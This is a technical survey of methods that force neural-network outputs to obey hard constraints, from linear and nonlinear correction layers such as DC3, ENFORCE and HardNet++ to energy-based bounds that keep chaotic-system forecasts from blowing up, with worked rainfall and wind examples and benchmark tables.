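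There are infinitely many possible inputs, so a computer can't check the rules one input at a time. Duality, a standard result in linear programming, makes this unnecessary. Suppose the inequalities Px ≥ p describe the allowed inputs. A linear function zᵀx is at least r on all of them exactly when some list of non-negative multipliers λ satisfies Pᵀλ = z and pᵀλ ≥ r. Multiplying each input inequality by its multiplier and adding the results proves the bound. Finding F and the multipliers is then a linear program, which a solver handles once, before training. This works when the limits b depend linearly on the input and A is fixed. If A also depends linearly on the input, the search becomes a larger problem called a semidefinite program, and it can miss some valid choices of F.

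The guarantee covers only inputs in the range the developer specified, since a safe network may break the rules outside that range. HardNet-Aff and CAffNet have no such restriction. There may also be no linear function that obeys the rules everywhere, even if every input has permitted outputs.

Constante Flores and colleagues prove universal approximation for a flexible family of safe networks. In practice they compute a single linear safe network, which is enough for universal approximation if it satisfies every inequality with some slack. As the task output approaches a permitted target, its violations shrink towards zero but the safe network's slack does not, so α also shrinks to zero.

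They tested the method on choosing a portfolio of bonds and on setting generator outputs in power grids to minimize cost. The gap in the table is the average percentage difference from the best possible objective value. Buses are the connection points in the grid.

| Task | Gap, combined | Gap, safe network alone | Time, combined | Time, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 2.35% | 48.56% | 2.8 ms | 0.2 ms |
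| 14-bus grid | 0.00% | 31.15% | 2.1 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 30-bus grid | 0.00% | 10.20% | 2.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| 57-bus grid | 0.21% | 8.86% | 2.2 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 118-bus grid | 1.27% | 21.51% | 2.3 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 200-bus grid | 0.99% | 11.54% | 2.5 ms | 5.5 ms |

The combined network showed no violations on any task. The largest grid had 1,527 outputs and 1,496 rules, far more than CAffNet could enumerate. DC3 took over 300 milliseconds per problem and broke inequality rules on every task. The Gurobi solver, however, gave exact answers and was faster than the network on the four smaller problems, though it ran on a laptop processor while the networks ran on a GPU. The network's running time barely grew with grid size, so the method makes most sense for problems larger than these.

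Training can also give poor results if the task network doesn't first learn to imitate the safe one. Constante Flores and colleagues usually included this step. Without it, the gap on the 30-bus grid was 10.60% instead of 0.00%, about as bad as using the safe network alone. On the other grids, the step made little difference.

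## Iterative correction for nonlinear rules

The exact layers for linear rules work because a linear rule has the same slope everywhere. If moving an output by 0.1 mm reduces a violation by some amount, moving it by 1 mm reduces the violation by ten times as much, so a formula can calculate the whole correction in advance. The slope of a nonlinear rule changes as the output moves, so a correction based on the slope at the starting point can fall short or overshoot.

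Nonlinear rules often come from multiplying two outputs. For example, suppose a network that predicts how a refinery should blend its fuels predicts both the sulphur content and the flow of a stream. The amount of sulphur in the stream is the product of the two. Other rules, such as requiring a path to avoid an obstacle, have non-convex feasible sets.

A formula is enough to enforce a few nonlinear rules. For example, a layer can enforce a wind-speed limit of 40 m/s by scaling down any wind that exceeds it. For most nonlinear rules, the layer has to move the output a little, recalculate the rule's slopes and repeat. This works with almost any rule whose slopes a computer can calculate, but the output usually ends up only within a small tolerance of the limit.

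### Gradient steps on the violation

Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) introduced DC3 (Deep Constraint Completion and Correction), the method used for comparison in several of the tests above.

In completion, the network predicts only some of the outputs, and the layer solves the equality rules for the rest. For instance, total rain t is the sum of convective rain c and large-scale rain, so once the network has predicted t and c, large-scale rain must be t − c. If an equation can't be rearranged this way, a numerical solver has to find the missing values, which takes longer.

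Correction deals with the inequalities. The layer applies gradient descent to the outputs instead of the weights, and each step lowers the squared violation:

y ← y − η · ∇ Σᵢ max(0, gᵢ(x, y))²

In the rainfall example, the violation is v = c − t. With a step size η of 0.1, each step raises t by 0.2v and lowers c by 0.2v, which multiplies the violation by 0.6. The raw output (2, 3) becomes (2.2, 2.8), then (2.32, 2.68), and continues towards (2.5, 2.5). After ten steps the violation is about 0.006 mm, and it never reaches zero. A step size of 0.25 would remove the violation in one step, while 0.5 would overshoot to (3, 2). The best step size depends on the slopes of the rules, so for a curved rule it differs from point to point.

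DC3 typically takes a few correction steps during training and more at inference. Convergence is guaranteed only for linear rules, but it is likely for other rules if the raw output starts close to the feasible set.

A poster on *DC3* reports objective values 8% to 11% from the best possible. DC3 was 78 times as fast as the neural-network solver qpth on convex problems and nine times as fast as the conventional solver IPOPT on a non-convex task. *ENFORCE*, by Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, later reported a larger gap on non-convex problems with 200 outputs and 150 linear equalities. IPOPT reached an objective of −10.64, where lower is better, and DC3 reached only −6.27. These problems had no inequalities, so the correction steps can't explain the gap. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann attribute it to completion, which they consider less stable in training than projection.

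### Projecting onto a straightened rule

ENFORCE replaces each curved rule with a straight one that has the same value and slope at the current output. It projects onto the straight rule with the formula for linear equalities, then straightens the original rule again at the new point. If c(x, y) = 0 lists the equality rules and B is the matrix of their slopes, each step is

y ← y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ c(x, y)

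Suppose a wind forecast has an eastward component u of 30 m/s and a northward component v of 40 m/s, so its speed is 50 m/s. The layer has to reduce the speed to the limit of 40 m/s, where u² + v² = 1600. Each step replaces the speed s with (s + 1600/s)/2, which gives 41, then 40.012, then 40.000002. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would usually need many more steps to get this close.

The number of steps varies with the forecast, because the layer stops when the violation falls below a tolerance (10⁻⁶ at inference in the function-fitting tests) or after a maximum number of steps. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove convergence if the rules are smooth, their slopes are linearly independent at a permitted point, and the raw output starts close enough to that point. The theorem does not give the required distance for a particular network.

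ENFORCE handles each inequality by adding a multiplier and an equation that links the multiplier to the inequality. There can be more inequalities than outputs, but not more equalities than outputs.

An ENFORCE step, unlike projection onto a convex set, can increase the squared error even when the true value obeys the rules. This happens because the step uses a linear approximation of the rules, which can exclude the true value. During training, the layer therefore applies its correction only when a first projection doesn't make the predictions worse. A penalty on the size of the correction also keeps the raw predictions close to values that obey the rules, and in one test it halved the number of steps needed at inference.

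Lastrucci and Schweidtmann tested inequalities on a curve that touches its upper and lower limits at its peaks and troughs. To imitate a biased sensor, they shifted the training labels outwards by 0.1 and added noise. An ordinary network broke the upper limit in 15% of its test predictions and the lower limit in 9%. A penalised network broke the upper limit in 4%, and ENFORCE broke neither. All three were about equally accurate. ENFORCE needed four or five steps on average and took about 100 times as long as the ordinary network, though still only 20 milliseconds.

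A larger test had 200 outputs and 150 nonlinear equalities. ENFORCE satisfied all the equalities to within its tolerance, and its objective was within 6% of IPOPT's. A penalised network violated them by up to 79. ENFORCE solved 833 problems in 0.14 seconds, while IPOPT took 3.4 seconds, even assuming that each problem had its own processor. The computation in each ENFORCE step grows with the cube of the number of equalities, so problems with many hundreds of them could be slow.

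### Solving the conditions for the nearest point

Each ENFORCE step measures distance from the latest point, so the final point isn't necessarily the permitted one nearest to the raw output. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) introduced KKT-Hardnet, which instead solves the KKT conditions for that nearest point.

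The method gives each inequality a multiplier λ and a slack s, which is the room left before the limit, so that g + s = 0. The KKT conditions require that neither is negative and at least one is zero, which a single equation expresses:

λ + s − √(λ² + s²) = 0

The KKT conditions are now a list of equations F = 0. Each step of Newton's method solves the linear system J·Δ = −F, where J contains the partial derivatives of the equations and Δ is the proposed change to the outputs, multipliers and slacks. The layer applies all or part of that change, then repeats the process. In the tests, the target tolerance was 10⁻⁶ and the layer took up to 30 or 100 steps. If J has no inverse, the layer can use a damped step instead.

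For a non-convex set, however, several points can satisfy the conditions, and finding the nearest one would require a global search. Iftakher and colleagues therefore accept any permitted point that satisfies the conditions. They also suggest first training the network without the layer, so that Newton's method starts from a reasonable prediction.

The main test of KKT-Hardnet on inequalities was a fuel-blending problem. Streams with 3% and 1% sulphur enter a shared pool, and a stream with 2% bypasses it. The two products may contain at most 2.5% and 1.5% sulphur. On validation data, KKT-Hardnet reduced the average violation from 551 to 0.00001, but its squared error was 92, compared with 68 for an ordinary network and 71 for a penalised one.

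The loss of accuracy was far larger in a simulation of separating two refrigerants, where the outputs had to satisfy six balance equations. The correction raised the squared error from 0.00000004 to 0.11. Iftakher and colleagues suggest that the data may not satisfy the equations. Four of the equations are linear in the outputs, and the data satisfied those almost perfectly. Enforcing only those four lowered the error from 0.00019 to 0.00015.

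Lastrucci and Schweidtmann repeated both tests and got different results. On the blending problem, KKT-Hardnet's error was 54, lower than the ordinary network's 64 and ENFORCE's 61. On the refrigerant problem, the ordinary network fitted the data very closely and broke the equations by at most 0.003, so the data must nearly satisfy them. KKT-Hardnet's error was about 900 times ENFORCE's on this problem, so imperfect data can't fully explain KKT-Hardnet's loss of accuracy.

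KKT-Hardnet was also slow, taking 17 hours to train on the blending problem, compared with 67 minutes for ENFORCE. A faster rewrite took 57 minutes but left some constraints violated.

### HardNet++ and damping

Repeatedly applying the HardNet-Aff formula to linear approximations of the rules can get stuck, because the formula preserves the values of satisfied rules. Suppose the wind speed must be at most 40 m/s and the northward component v must not be negative. The raw output (u, v) = (30, 50) satisfies the second rule, so the layer keeps v at 50, and no value of u can bring the speed below 50 m/s.

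Min and Azizan, with Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim, solved this problem in *HardNet++* (2026) by adding a positive damping number ε:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Here J contains the slopes of all the rules, and r contains their violations, with zeros for satisfied inequalities. Damping lets the values of satisfied rules change a little. It also removes the rank condition, because JJᵀ + εI is always invertible, however many rules there are.

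With ε = 0.3, the first step moves the rainfall forecast from (2, 3) to (2.65, 2.85). Each step removes about four-fifths of the remaining violation, and the forecast approaches (2.81, 2.81), which lies between HardNet-Aff's (3, 3) and the nearest permitted point, (2.5, 2.5). Damping matters more when convective rain must also make up at least 90% of the total. Under that added rule, HardNet-Aff's forecast jumped to 12 mm, while the damped layer's forecast converges to (2.66, 2.66).

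The convergence theorem concerns V, half the sum of the squared violations. V shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step under three conditions:

- The values of the rules change at a limited rate as the output moves.
- The slope of V changes at a rate of at most L, and ε is greater than L/2.
- Wherever V is above zero, its squared slope is at least 2μV for some fixed positive μ.

The last condition rules out points where a violation remains but V is flat. For instance, if a robot's predicted position is exactly at the centre of a round obstacle, the slope of V is zero in every direction, so the correction doesn't move it.

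The task was to plan ten moves of a simulated wheeled robot around an obstacle. It had 50 outputs and 80 rules, including 30 equations of motion, and the layer took 500 steps. The table gives results for 100 starting positions, with objective values relative to IPOPT's.

| Measure | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average extra cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest violation, motion equations | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
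| Largest violation, control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation, obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ had by far the lowest cost and the smallest inequality violations, but some violations remained even after 500 steps. DC3 solves the motion equations by completion, so it satisfied them exactly.

The experiment used ε = 0.3, which is too small for the theorem to apply. Most of the motion equations subtract one predicted position from the next, which alone makes L at least 2, so the theorem would require ε to exceed 1. The good results are therefore empirical evidence that the method works, and the proof does not guarantee them.

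### Skipping rules that are far from their limits

Every HardNet++ step uses the slopes of all the rules, although most rules may be far from their limits. In a power grid, for example, most lines carry much less than they can. Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, leave such rules out of the calculation. With a margin of 20%, the rule for a line that can carry 100 units is included only when the line carries at least 80. The layer repeats this check at every step, so it includes a rule again if the output moves close to that rule's limit.

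The convergence theorem still holds under the same conditions. A satisfied inequality adds nothing to V or its slope, so V still falls when the inequality is left out, although the direction of the correction changes.

Goertzen and colleagues tested this on a grid with 118 connection points, using the full alternating-current equations. The network predicted 344 numbers subject to 835 rules. They applied screening only to the 372 limits on line flows and kept the other rules in every step. The table gives averages over 200 patterns of demand.

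| Correction | Flow limits used per step | Time per problem | Cost compared with IPOPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, no screening | 372 | 34.4 ms | +0.20% |
| 100 steps, screening | 21.5 | 6.1 ms | +0.18% |
| 100 steps, no screening | 372 | 7.5 ms | −2.94% |

The fall from 34.4 to 6.1 milliseconds comes mostly from taking 100 steps instead of 500. At 100 steps, screening saves only 1.4 milliseconds, but without it, 100 steps are too few. Satisfied rules slow the correction, so leaving out the distant ones lets it finish sooner. The negative cost in the last row means the answers had a lower cost than the solver's because they broke the rules.

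Screening did not reduce accuracy in this test. The average cost was slightly lower, and Goertzen and colleagues describe the violations as comparable to those of the 500-step version. That version's largest violations were 0.0022 for equalities and 0.026 for inequalities, so neither version satisfied the rules exactly. IPOPT took 11.4 seconds per problem, but it ran on two processor cores while the networks ran on a GPU.

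Leaving out every satisfied inequality raised the cost to 2.11% above IPOPT's, even with 500 steps. Cheap generators tend to run close to their limits, and a correction that leaves those limits out can shift production to more expensive generators.

To save time, the layer screens rules for a whole batch at once, keeping a rule for every problem if any of them needs it. The corrected output for one pattern of demand can therefore depend on which other patterns are in the same batch. Processing problems one at a time avoids this.

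Goertzen and colleagues also prove universal approximation for any fixed number of steps. Damping limits the length of each step to 1/(2√ε) times the size of the violation. If the raw network is close to a permitted target, its violations are small, so the corrections can't move it far from that target.

### DiffSlack and a path with 200 rules

DiffSlack, which Wang and colleagues built for planning a car's path, uses a slack variable s to turn each inequality g ≤ 0 into the equation g + s² = 0. Since s² cannot be negative, any solution obeys the inequality. KKT-Hardnet also uses slacks, but DiffSlack has no multipliers, and its network predicts the slacks together with the path.

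The rainfall example shows why predicting the slack variables helps. The correct forecast (2, 1.5) obeys c ≤ t with 0.5 mm to spare, so s should be √0.5, or about 0.71. With a good prediction of s, the correction leaves this forecast unchanged. If s started at zero, the equation would not hold, and a correction for this rule alone would move the forecast to (1.75, 1.75).

The update resembles ENFORCE's, with a damping value of 0.0001 and a weighting that penalizes changes to the path five times as heavily as changes to the slacks. It stops when every equation is off by less than 0.001, or after 50 steps. Convergence is again local, so the path and slacks together must start near a solution. Wang and colleagues therefore train the network with penalties for the first 300 passes through the data, while it also learns to predict the slacks, and activate the layer only for the last 100.

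Each path in the test had 40 points. Three circles approximated the car's body at each point, which gave 120 collision rules. There were also 40 curvature rules and 40 spacing rules. These rules are coupled, because moving one point changes the curvature and spacing on both sides of it. The test set contained 20,000 scenes with eight random obstacles each.

| Method | Collision-free paths | Time per path |
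|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 72.7% | 0.2 ms |
| DC3, 50 steps | 82.8% | 101 ms |
| DC3, 100 steps | 86.4% | 203 ms |
| ENFORCE, up to 50 steps | 84.1% | 110 ms |
| DiffSlack, up to 50 steps | 93.8% | 98 ms |
| Conventional optimiser | 82.4% | 1.5 s |
| Hybrid A*, a search method | 98.8% | 12.3 s |

DiffSlack was the most successful of the networks, but about 1,240 of its paths still hit an obstacle. Hybrid A* failed much less often, though it was over 100 times slower on an ordinary processor. The paths also had to be drivable. In a simulator, a car following DiffSlack's collision-free paths was typically 8 cm off course, compared with 11 cm for the other networks. A real car drove eight of DiffSlack's paths with an average sideways error of 4.6 cm.

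### When the correction fails

If the steps run out, the layer returns the latest point, even if it breaks the rules. Wang and colleagues show a path that took a sensible route but cut through part of an obstacle. Moving the points out of the obstacle bent the path too sharply and spread the points too far apart, and the remaining steps could not fix this. Allowing more steps helps only to a limited extent. DiffSlack's success rate rose quickly as the maximum went from 10 to 50 steps, but then levelled off. A system can detect these failures by calculating how much the returned point still breaks the rules.

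A poor starting point can cause larger errors. Suppose an output must be either at most 0 or at least 10, which the inequality y(10 − y) ≤ 0 expresses. At y = 4, the left side equals 24 and its slope is 2, so the linear approximation of the rule gives a step of −12. This moves the output to −8, although the nearest allowed value is 0. Strong damping prevents the overshoot but requires more steps. At y = 5 the slope is zero, so the output does not move, however strong the damping.

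Preliminary training reduces the number of poor starts. Without this first stage, DiffSlack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 89.7%, and its collision-free paths ended an average of 2.64 m from the goal instead of 0.35 m. DC3's success rate with 50 steps also fell, from 82.8% to 75.4%.

The feasible set under the same rule is in separate pieces, and small correction steps take an output of 4 down to 0 and an output of 6 up to 10. A slight change in the raw prediction can therefore put the final one in a different piece, and the layer cannot determine which piece contains the true value.

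For a car, the pieces are different routes around the obstacles. In another of DiffSlack's failures, the network predicted a route through a dense cluster of obstacles where no permitted path existed. There was a permitted route elsewhere, but small corrections cannot move a path across an obstacle. Wang and colleagues suggest training on more scenes with dense obstacles, so that the network predicts a better route before the correction begins.

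## Keeping long step-by-step forecasts bounded

The methods above each correct a single prediction, but many forecasts are long chains of predictions. A network predicts the state of the atmosphere or a fluid a short time ahead, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this for perhaps thousands of steps. Such a chain, called a rollout, can become wildly unrealistic even if every step obeys a given rule.

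Suppose a network feeds its rainfall forecast back in and doubles it each time, giving (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on. Every forecast obeys 0 ≤ c ≤ t, yet after 30 steps the total exceeds 2,000 km of rain. Limiting the change per step, as Francobaldi and Lombardi did for their time series, only slows the growth, because a value that can change by up to 1 per step can still change by 1,000 in 1,000 steps.

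### How small errors become blow-up

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially, so even a perfect model drifts from the true path if it starts slightly off. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) describes a network that emulates the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos. The network's error on a single step was only 0.4%, but it lost its forecasting skill within four steps.

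A long forecast will unavoidably drift from the true path. The real system still stays within a limited range, but a network's predictions may not. The network has learned from states inside that range, so once its errors carry the forecast outside, it is extrapolating, with no training data on how to return. The predicted values can then grow until the computer can no longer represent them, which researchers call blow-up.

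*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) notes that more and more models are stable over long rollouts, but usually after extensive tuning, and that even carefully tuned models can blow up. According to *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), long stable rollouts are achievable when the true behaviour is periodic or statistically steady, and many applications need only a short forecast. A guarantee that the forecast stays bounded matters most to someone who wants long-run averages, because a single overflow ruins the average.

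### An energy that has to fall

Many chaotic physical systems are dissipative. They lose energy, for example through friction, so every trajectory ends up in some bounded region and stays there, moving chaotically on an intricate set called the strange attractor. *Learning Chaotic Dynamics in Dissipative Systems* explains that many such systems have well-defined long-run statistics even though their path is unpredictable. A long forecast can therefore aim to reproduce these statistics.

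Control theorists prove that a system stays bounded by finding a suitable function V, called a Lyapunov function. It gives every state x a number that behaves like energy, though it needn't be the physical energy. V must grow without limit as x moves away in any direction, so the states with V ≤ c form a bounded region for any fixed level c. (Here c is a level of V and has nothing to do with convective rain.)

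The condition requires V to fall whenever it is above c. A trajectory inside the region then can't leave, because V changes continuously and would have to rise through values just above c, where it can only fall. If a trajectory starts outside, V falls for as long as it stays there. V can't level off at a value d above c, because the states with V between d and its starting value form a closed, bounded set. V falls at some minimum speed on that set, so it would drop below d in finite time.

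In 2024 Sunbochen Tang, Themistoklis Sapsis and Navid Azizan posted a method that builds this condition into a network. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026, as Chandler reports in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*. To avoid treating the inside and outside of the region separately, they use one slightly stricter condition for all states:

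dV/dt + V − c ≤ 0

Outside the region, V has to fall at a rate at least equal to its excess over c. The excess therefore shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ, and less than 1% of it remains after five units of time. Inside the region, V may rise, but at a rate no greater than the gap between V and c. The original condition didn't limit the rise inside the region, so the stricter one rules out some harmless motions.

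### One linear rule on the rate of change

The network in this method predicts the rate at which the state changes, f̂(x), and a standard numerical routine turns the rates into a rollout. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V(x) lists the slopes of V at x. The condition becomes

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ c − V(x)

V itself is curved, but the current state x is the network's input, so ∇V(x) and V(x) are just known numbers by the time the network makes its prediction. What remains is a single input-dependent linear rule on f. The formula for projecting onto one linear rule therefore applies:

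f*(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + V(x) − c) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

Suppose V is the squared distance from the origin, c is 16 and the state is (3, 4). Then V is 25 and its slopes are (6, 8). If the network predicts a rate of (1, 1), V would rise at a rate of 14, but it has to fall at a rate of at least 9. The formula subtracts 23/100 of (6, 8) from the prediction and returns (−0.38, −0.84), which makes V fall at exactly 9. The slopes of V are zero at the centre of the region, but the layer never divides by zero there because the rule already holds by a wide margin and no correction is needed.

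Tang, Sapsis and Azizan let V be any quadratic function with a single lowest point, so V ≤ c describes an ellipsoid. Training adjusts the ellipsoid's shape and centre and the level c along with the network's weights, so an expert needs to know only that the system is dissipative and doesn't have to supply V or c.

The loss includes λ times the ellipsoid's volume, which pushes training towards a small region. Without this term, many ellipsoids would fit the data equally well, because trajectories that stay inside one region also stay inside any larger region that contains it.

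### Three small chaotic systems

Tang, Sapsis and Azizan tested the method on three systems: Lorenz 63, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection; a five-variable version of Lorenz 96; and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, reduced to eight variables. The training data were sparse. For the last two systems, they consisted of four trajectories of 500 steps each, while the test rollouts ran for 50,000 steps.

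The table compares the network with and without the projection over 25 rollouts. The spectrum error measures how far the average distribution of energy over frequencies was from that of the true system.

| System | Rollouts that blew up without projection | Spectrum error without projection | Spectrum error with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 63 | 0 of 25 | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| Lorenz 96 | 24 of 25 | not computable | 0.0020% |
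| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, cut down | 6 of 25 | not computable | 0.0034% |

On Lorenz 63, the projection did not help, and the unconstrained network was very slightly more accurate. Tang, Sapsis and Azizan suggest that the unconstrained network stays stable because this system loses energy so strongly. On the other two systems, only the network with the projection produced usable statistics. The learned regions were fairly tight, since the highest value of V in the long rollouts came close to c.

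The plain network is a weak baseline, however. More data or the kind of tuning that other researchers rely on might have stabilised some of those rollouts, but without a proof that they would stay bounded.

### Does the proof survive time steps?

The proof applies to exact trajectories in continuous time, but a computer calculates them in discrete steps. These experiments used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with steps of 0.01 time units, each combining four evaluations of f*.

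The simplest numerical method, Euler's, replaces x with x + h·f, where h is the step size. For a quadratic V with matrix Q, this changes V by exactly

h·∇V(x)·f + h²·fᵀQf

The projection controls only the first term. The second is never negative, so a step can raise V even though the exact trajectory would lower it.

Runge–Kutta steps are more accurate but have the same weakness. Take a single variable with V = x², c = 1 and f = −300x. This rate obeys the condition everywhere, and every exact trajectory shrinks rapidly to zero. But a fourth-order Runge–Kutta step of 0.01 multiplies x by 1.375, so the computed rollout grows without bound. A network is unlikely to learn such a steep response from smooth data. The projected rollouts in the experiments stayed bounded, but the continuous-time theorem doesn't prove that they had to.

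Closing the gap requires a limit on the step size, which standard convergence theorems don't provide. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) explains that these theorems guarantee accuracy over a fixed period as the step size goes to zero, so they guarantee little at a fixed step size. *Direct Runge-Kutta Discretization Achieves Acceleration* (2018) extends an energy argument to Runge–Kutta steps in optimisation, and its limit on the step size h gets tighter as the energy grows. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves a separate error estimate for learned systems simulated in Runge–Kutta steps.

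Okamoto and Kojima, in *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics*, project learned dynamics onto a broader class of dissipative systems, which also covers the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (2026) argues that projection in continuous time can require a lot of computation and may reduce accuracy. It instead works in discrete time and constrains the weights of a network that predicts the next state directly, so no projection is necessary.

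### ECO: a rule for the step itself

*ECO* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2025) keeps the projection but applies it to the next state. Its method, the Energy-Constrained Operator, forecasts fields, such as the velocity at every point of a fluid. The underlying network is a neural operator, which maps one field to another and can work on grids of different resolution. The energy V is a weighted sum, over the grid points, of the squared difference between the field and a central field. Training sets both the weights and the central field.

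If w is the current field and w′ the next one, the condition is

V(w′) ≤ α · max(V(w), c)

where α is slightly below 1. Outside the region, V has to shrink by at least the factor α at every step. From inside, the next field must also be inside. With the α of 0.99 that Tang and colleagues used, a rollout that starts at ten times the level c gets inside within about 230 steps.

This rule is quadratic in the predicted field, so the linear formula doesn't work. But because there is only one rule and its feasible set is an ellipsoid, another formula can move a forbidden forecast to the boundary without iteration. Suppose V = u² + 4v², the limit is 25, and the raw forecast is (3, 4), measured from the centre. The layer divides (3, 4) by its length to get (0.6, 0.8), multiplies by 5, the square root of the limit, and halves the second number because v² has a weight of 4. The result, (3, 2), is on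 the boundary. The nearest permitted point is about (2.48, 2.17), so this isn't an orthogonal projection, and the proof that the squared error cannot grow doesn't apply.

A hard switch between corrected and uncorrected forecasts would make it difficult to learn V, because a switch has no useful gradient. ECO blends the two with a steep sigmoid instead. Close to the limit, a little of the forbidden forecast gets through, and V can exceed its limit by a factor of up to (1 + δ)², where

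δ = 1 / (2kb + 2√(2kb))

Here b is the limit and k is the steepness of the sigmoid. With k = 100 and any limit of at least 1, the excess is below 0.9%. Setting α to 0.99 offsets this, since 1.0088 × 0.99 is less than 1. The theorem therefore covers the steps the model takes, however much time each one represents.

### Results on fluid-like systems

Tang and colleagues tested ECO on the full Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and on the Navier–Stokes equations for a two-dimensional fluid at Reynolds numbers of 40 and 500 (the higher number means more turbulence). They used two common types of network, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) and DeepONet. The rollouts shown in detail had between 2,000 and 10,000 steps.

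The first measure in the table compares how often each value occurs in the predicted and true fields. The second compares how energy is spread over large and small patterns. Both are zero for a perfect match. All the figures are for the grid used in training.

| System and network | Value mismatch: unconstrained | Value mismatch: ECO | Spectrum mismatch: unconstrained | Spectrum mismatch: ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
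| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, FNO | 5.21 | 0.091 | 29.3 | 0.03 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, DeepONet | 3.36 | 0.030 | 32.9 | 0.13 |
| Fluid, Reynolds 40, FNO | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Fluid, Reynolds 40, DeepONet | 1.07 | 0.003 | 14.9 | 0.81 |
| Fluid, Reynolds 500, FNO | 1.53 | 0.004 | 12.8 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the unconstrained network already had reasonable statistics and ECO gained little, so the much larger improvements elsewhere come mainly from preventing runaway rollouts. On a grid twice as fine in each direction, the same unconstrained network did much worse, with a value mismatch of 0.36, while ECO stayed at 0.046.

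A shorter conference version, *ECO* by Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2026), describes this work as the first to establish such formal guarantees for chaotic models learned from data. That is true only if the claim is read narrowly, because the 2024 method already had a guarantee in continuous time, and *Bounded nonlinear forecasts of partially observed geophysical systems with physics-constrained deep learning* (2022) had imposed a boundedness constraint on learned geophysical models.

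### Bounded but possibly wrong

Boundedness is a weak property, since even a network that always predicts the central field has it. The good statistics in these tests come from the data and the training, and no theorem guarantees them for another system.

The region isn't guaranteed to be tight either, because its tightness depends on the volume penalty. Both studies describe the learned ellipsoid as an outer estimate of the strange attractor, but the proof establishes this only for the learned model's attractor. The real attractor appears to fit inside the ellipsoid in the published plots, but this is an empirical observation. If the penalty is too large or the data contain too few extreme events, training could settle on an ellipsoid that excludes states the real system can reach, and the model could then never stay in them. This is a real possibility for rare extremes, which are often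 the main reason people want a long simulation.

A limit on total energy also only loosely constrains the value at any single point. Since V adds up contributions from the whole grid, one point can take a large value if the others stay close to the centre. Halving the grid spacing in two dimensions quarters each point's share of the sum, which doubles the largest deviation the limit allows there. Rules such as non-negative rainfall would still need their own layer.

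Clipping every value to a generous fixed range also prevents blow-up, with less computation. ECO's main results compare it only with unconstrained versions of the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a learned energy. Clipping would probably do worse on statistics, because a runaway forecast could stay at the edge of the range, but this is a guess.

All of these are model systems, ranging from three variables to a two-dimensional fluid in a periodic box, and Tang and colleagues leave larger, more realistic systems to future work. *CasEm* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) applies a different approach to such a system, the global climate, but does not guarantee boundedness. It runs a separate model of a few physical totals alongside the main network and uses that model's forecasts to correct the full state. In ten-year simulations, a model of regional water totals cut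 the error in the time-averaged state by 67% for one existing network and 46% for another, while adding less than 3% to the running time.

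## Forecasts that give probabilities

Many users of a forecast need the probabilities of different outcomes, which a single predicted value can't give. A common solution is to produce a set of samples, each a complete possible outcome. If 30 of 100 weather samples have more than 10 mm of rain, the chance of that much rain is about 30%. Hard rules then have to hold for each sample as well as for the average.

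### Why every sample must obey the rules

The average of a forecast's samples can satisfy a constraint that some of the samples violate. Suppose a rainfall forecast consists of two equally likely samples of total rain t and convective rain c, (3, 1) and (1, 2), in mm. Their average, (2, 1.5), satisfies 0 ≤ c ≤ t and matches the truth in the running example. But the second sample has 2 mm of convective rain in a total of 1 mm, so the forecast gives a 50% probability to an impossible outcome.

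A hydrologist might feed each sample into a flood model, which would then simulate a river under impossible rain. Assigning probability to impossible outcomes also leaves less for outcomes that can happen.

If the feasible set has gaps, even a perfect forecast can have an average that violates the constraint, as in the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side. The constraint therefore has to apply to each sample.

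### What clipping does to a distribution

Many networks forecast a normal distribution by predicting its mean and standard deviation. A normal distribution has no lower bound, so a rainfall forecast of this kind always gives some probability to negative rainfall. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1 mm, that probability is 15.9%. The simplest fix is to replace every negative sample with zero.

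Clipping moves the whole 15.9% onto exactly zero. Bekele and D'Oria use two standard formulas for the result, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the probability below a given point:

chance of exactly zero = Φ(−μ/σ)

new mean = σ·φ(μ/σ) + μ·Φ(μ/σ)

In the example, the new mean is 0.242 + 0.841, or about 1.08 mm. It rises because clipping moves some samples up and none down. If 1 mm was the correct mean, the forecasts for 100 such days would overstate total rainfall by about 8 mm, even though each clipped sample moves closer to the true value, which cannot be negative. The proof that projection never increases the squared error applies to each sample, but not to their average.

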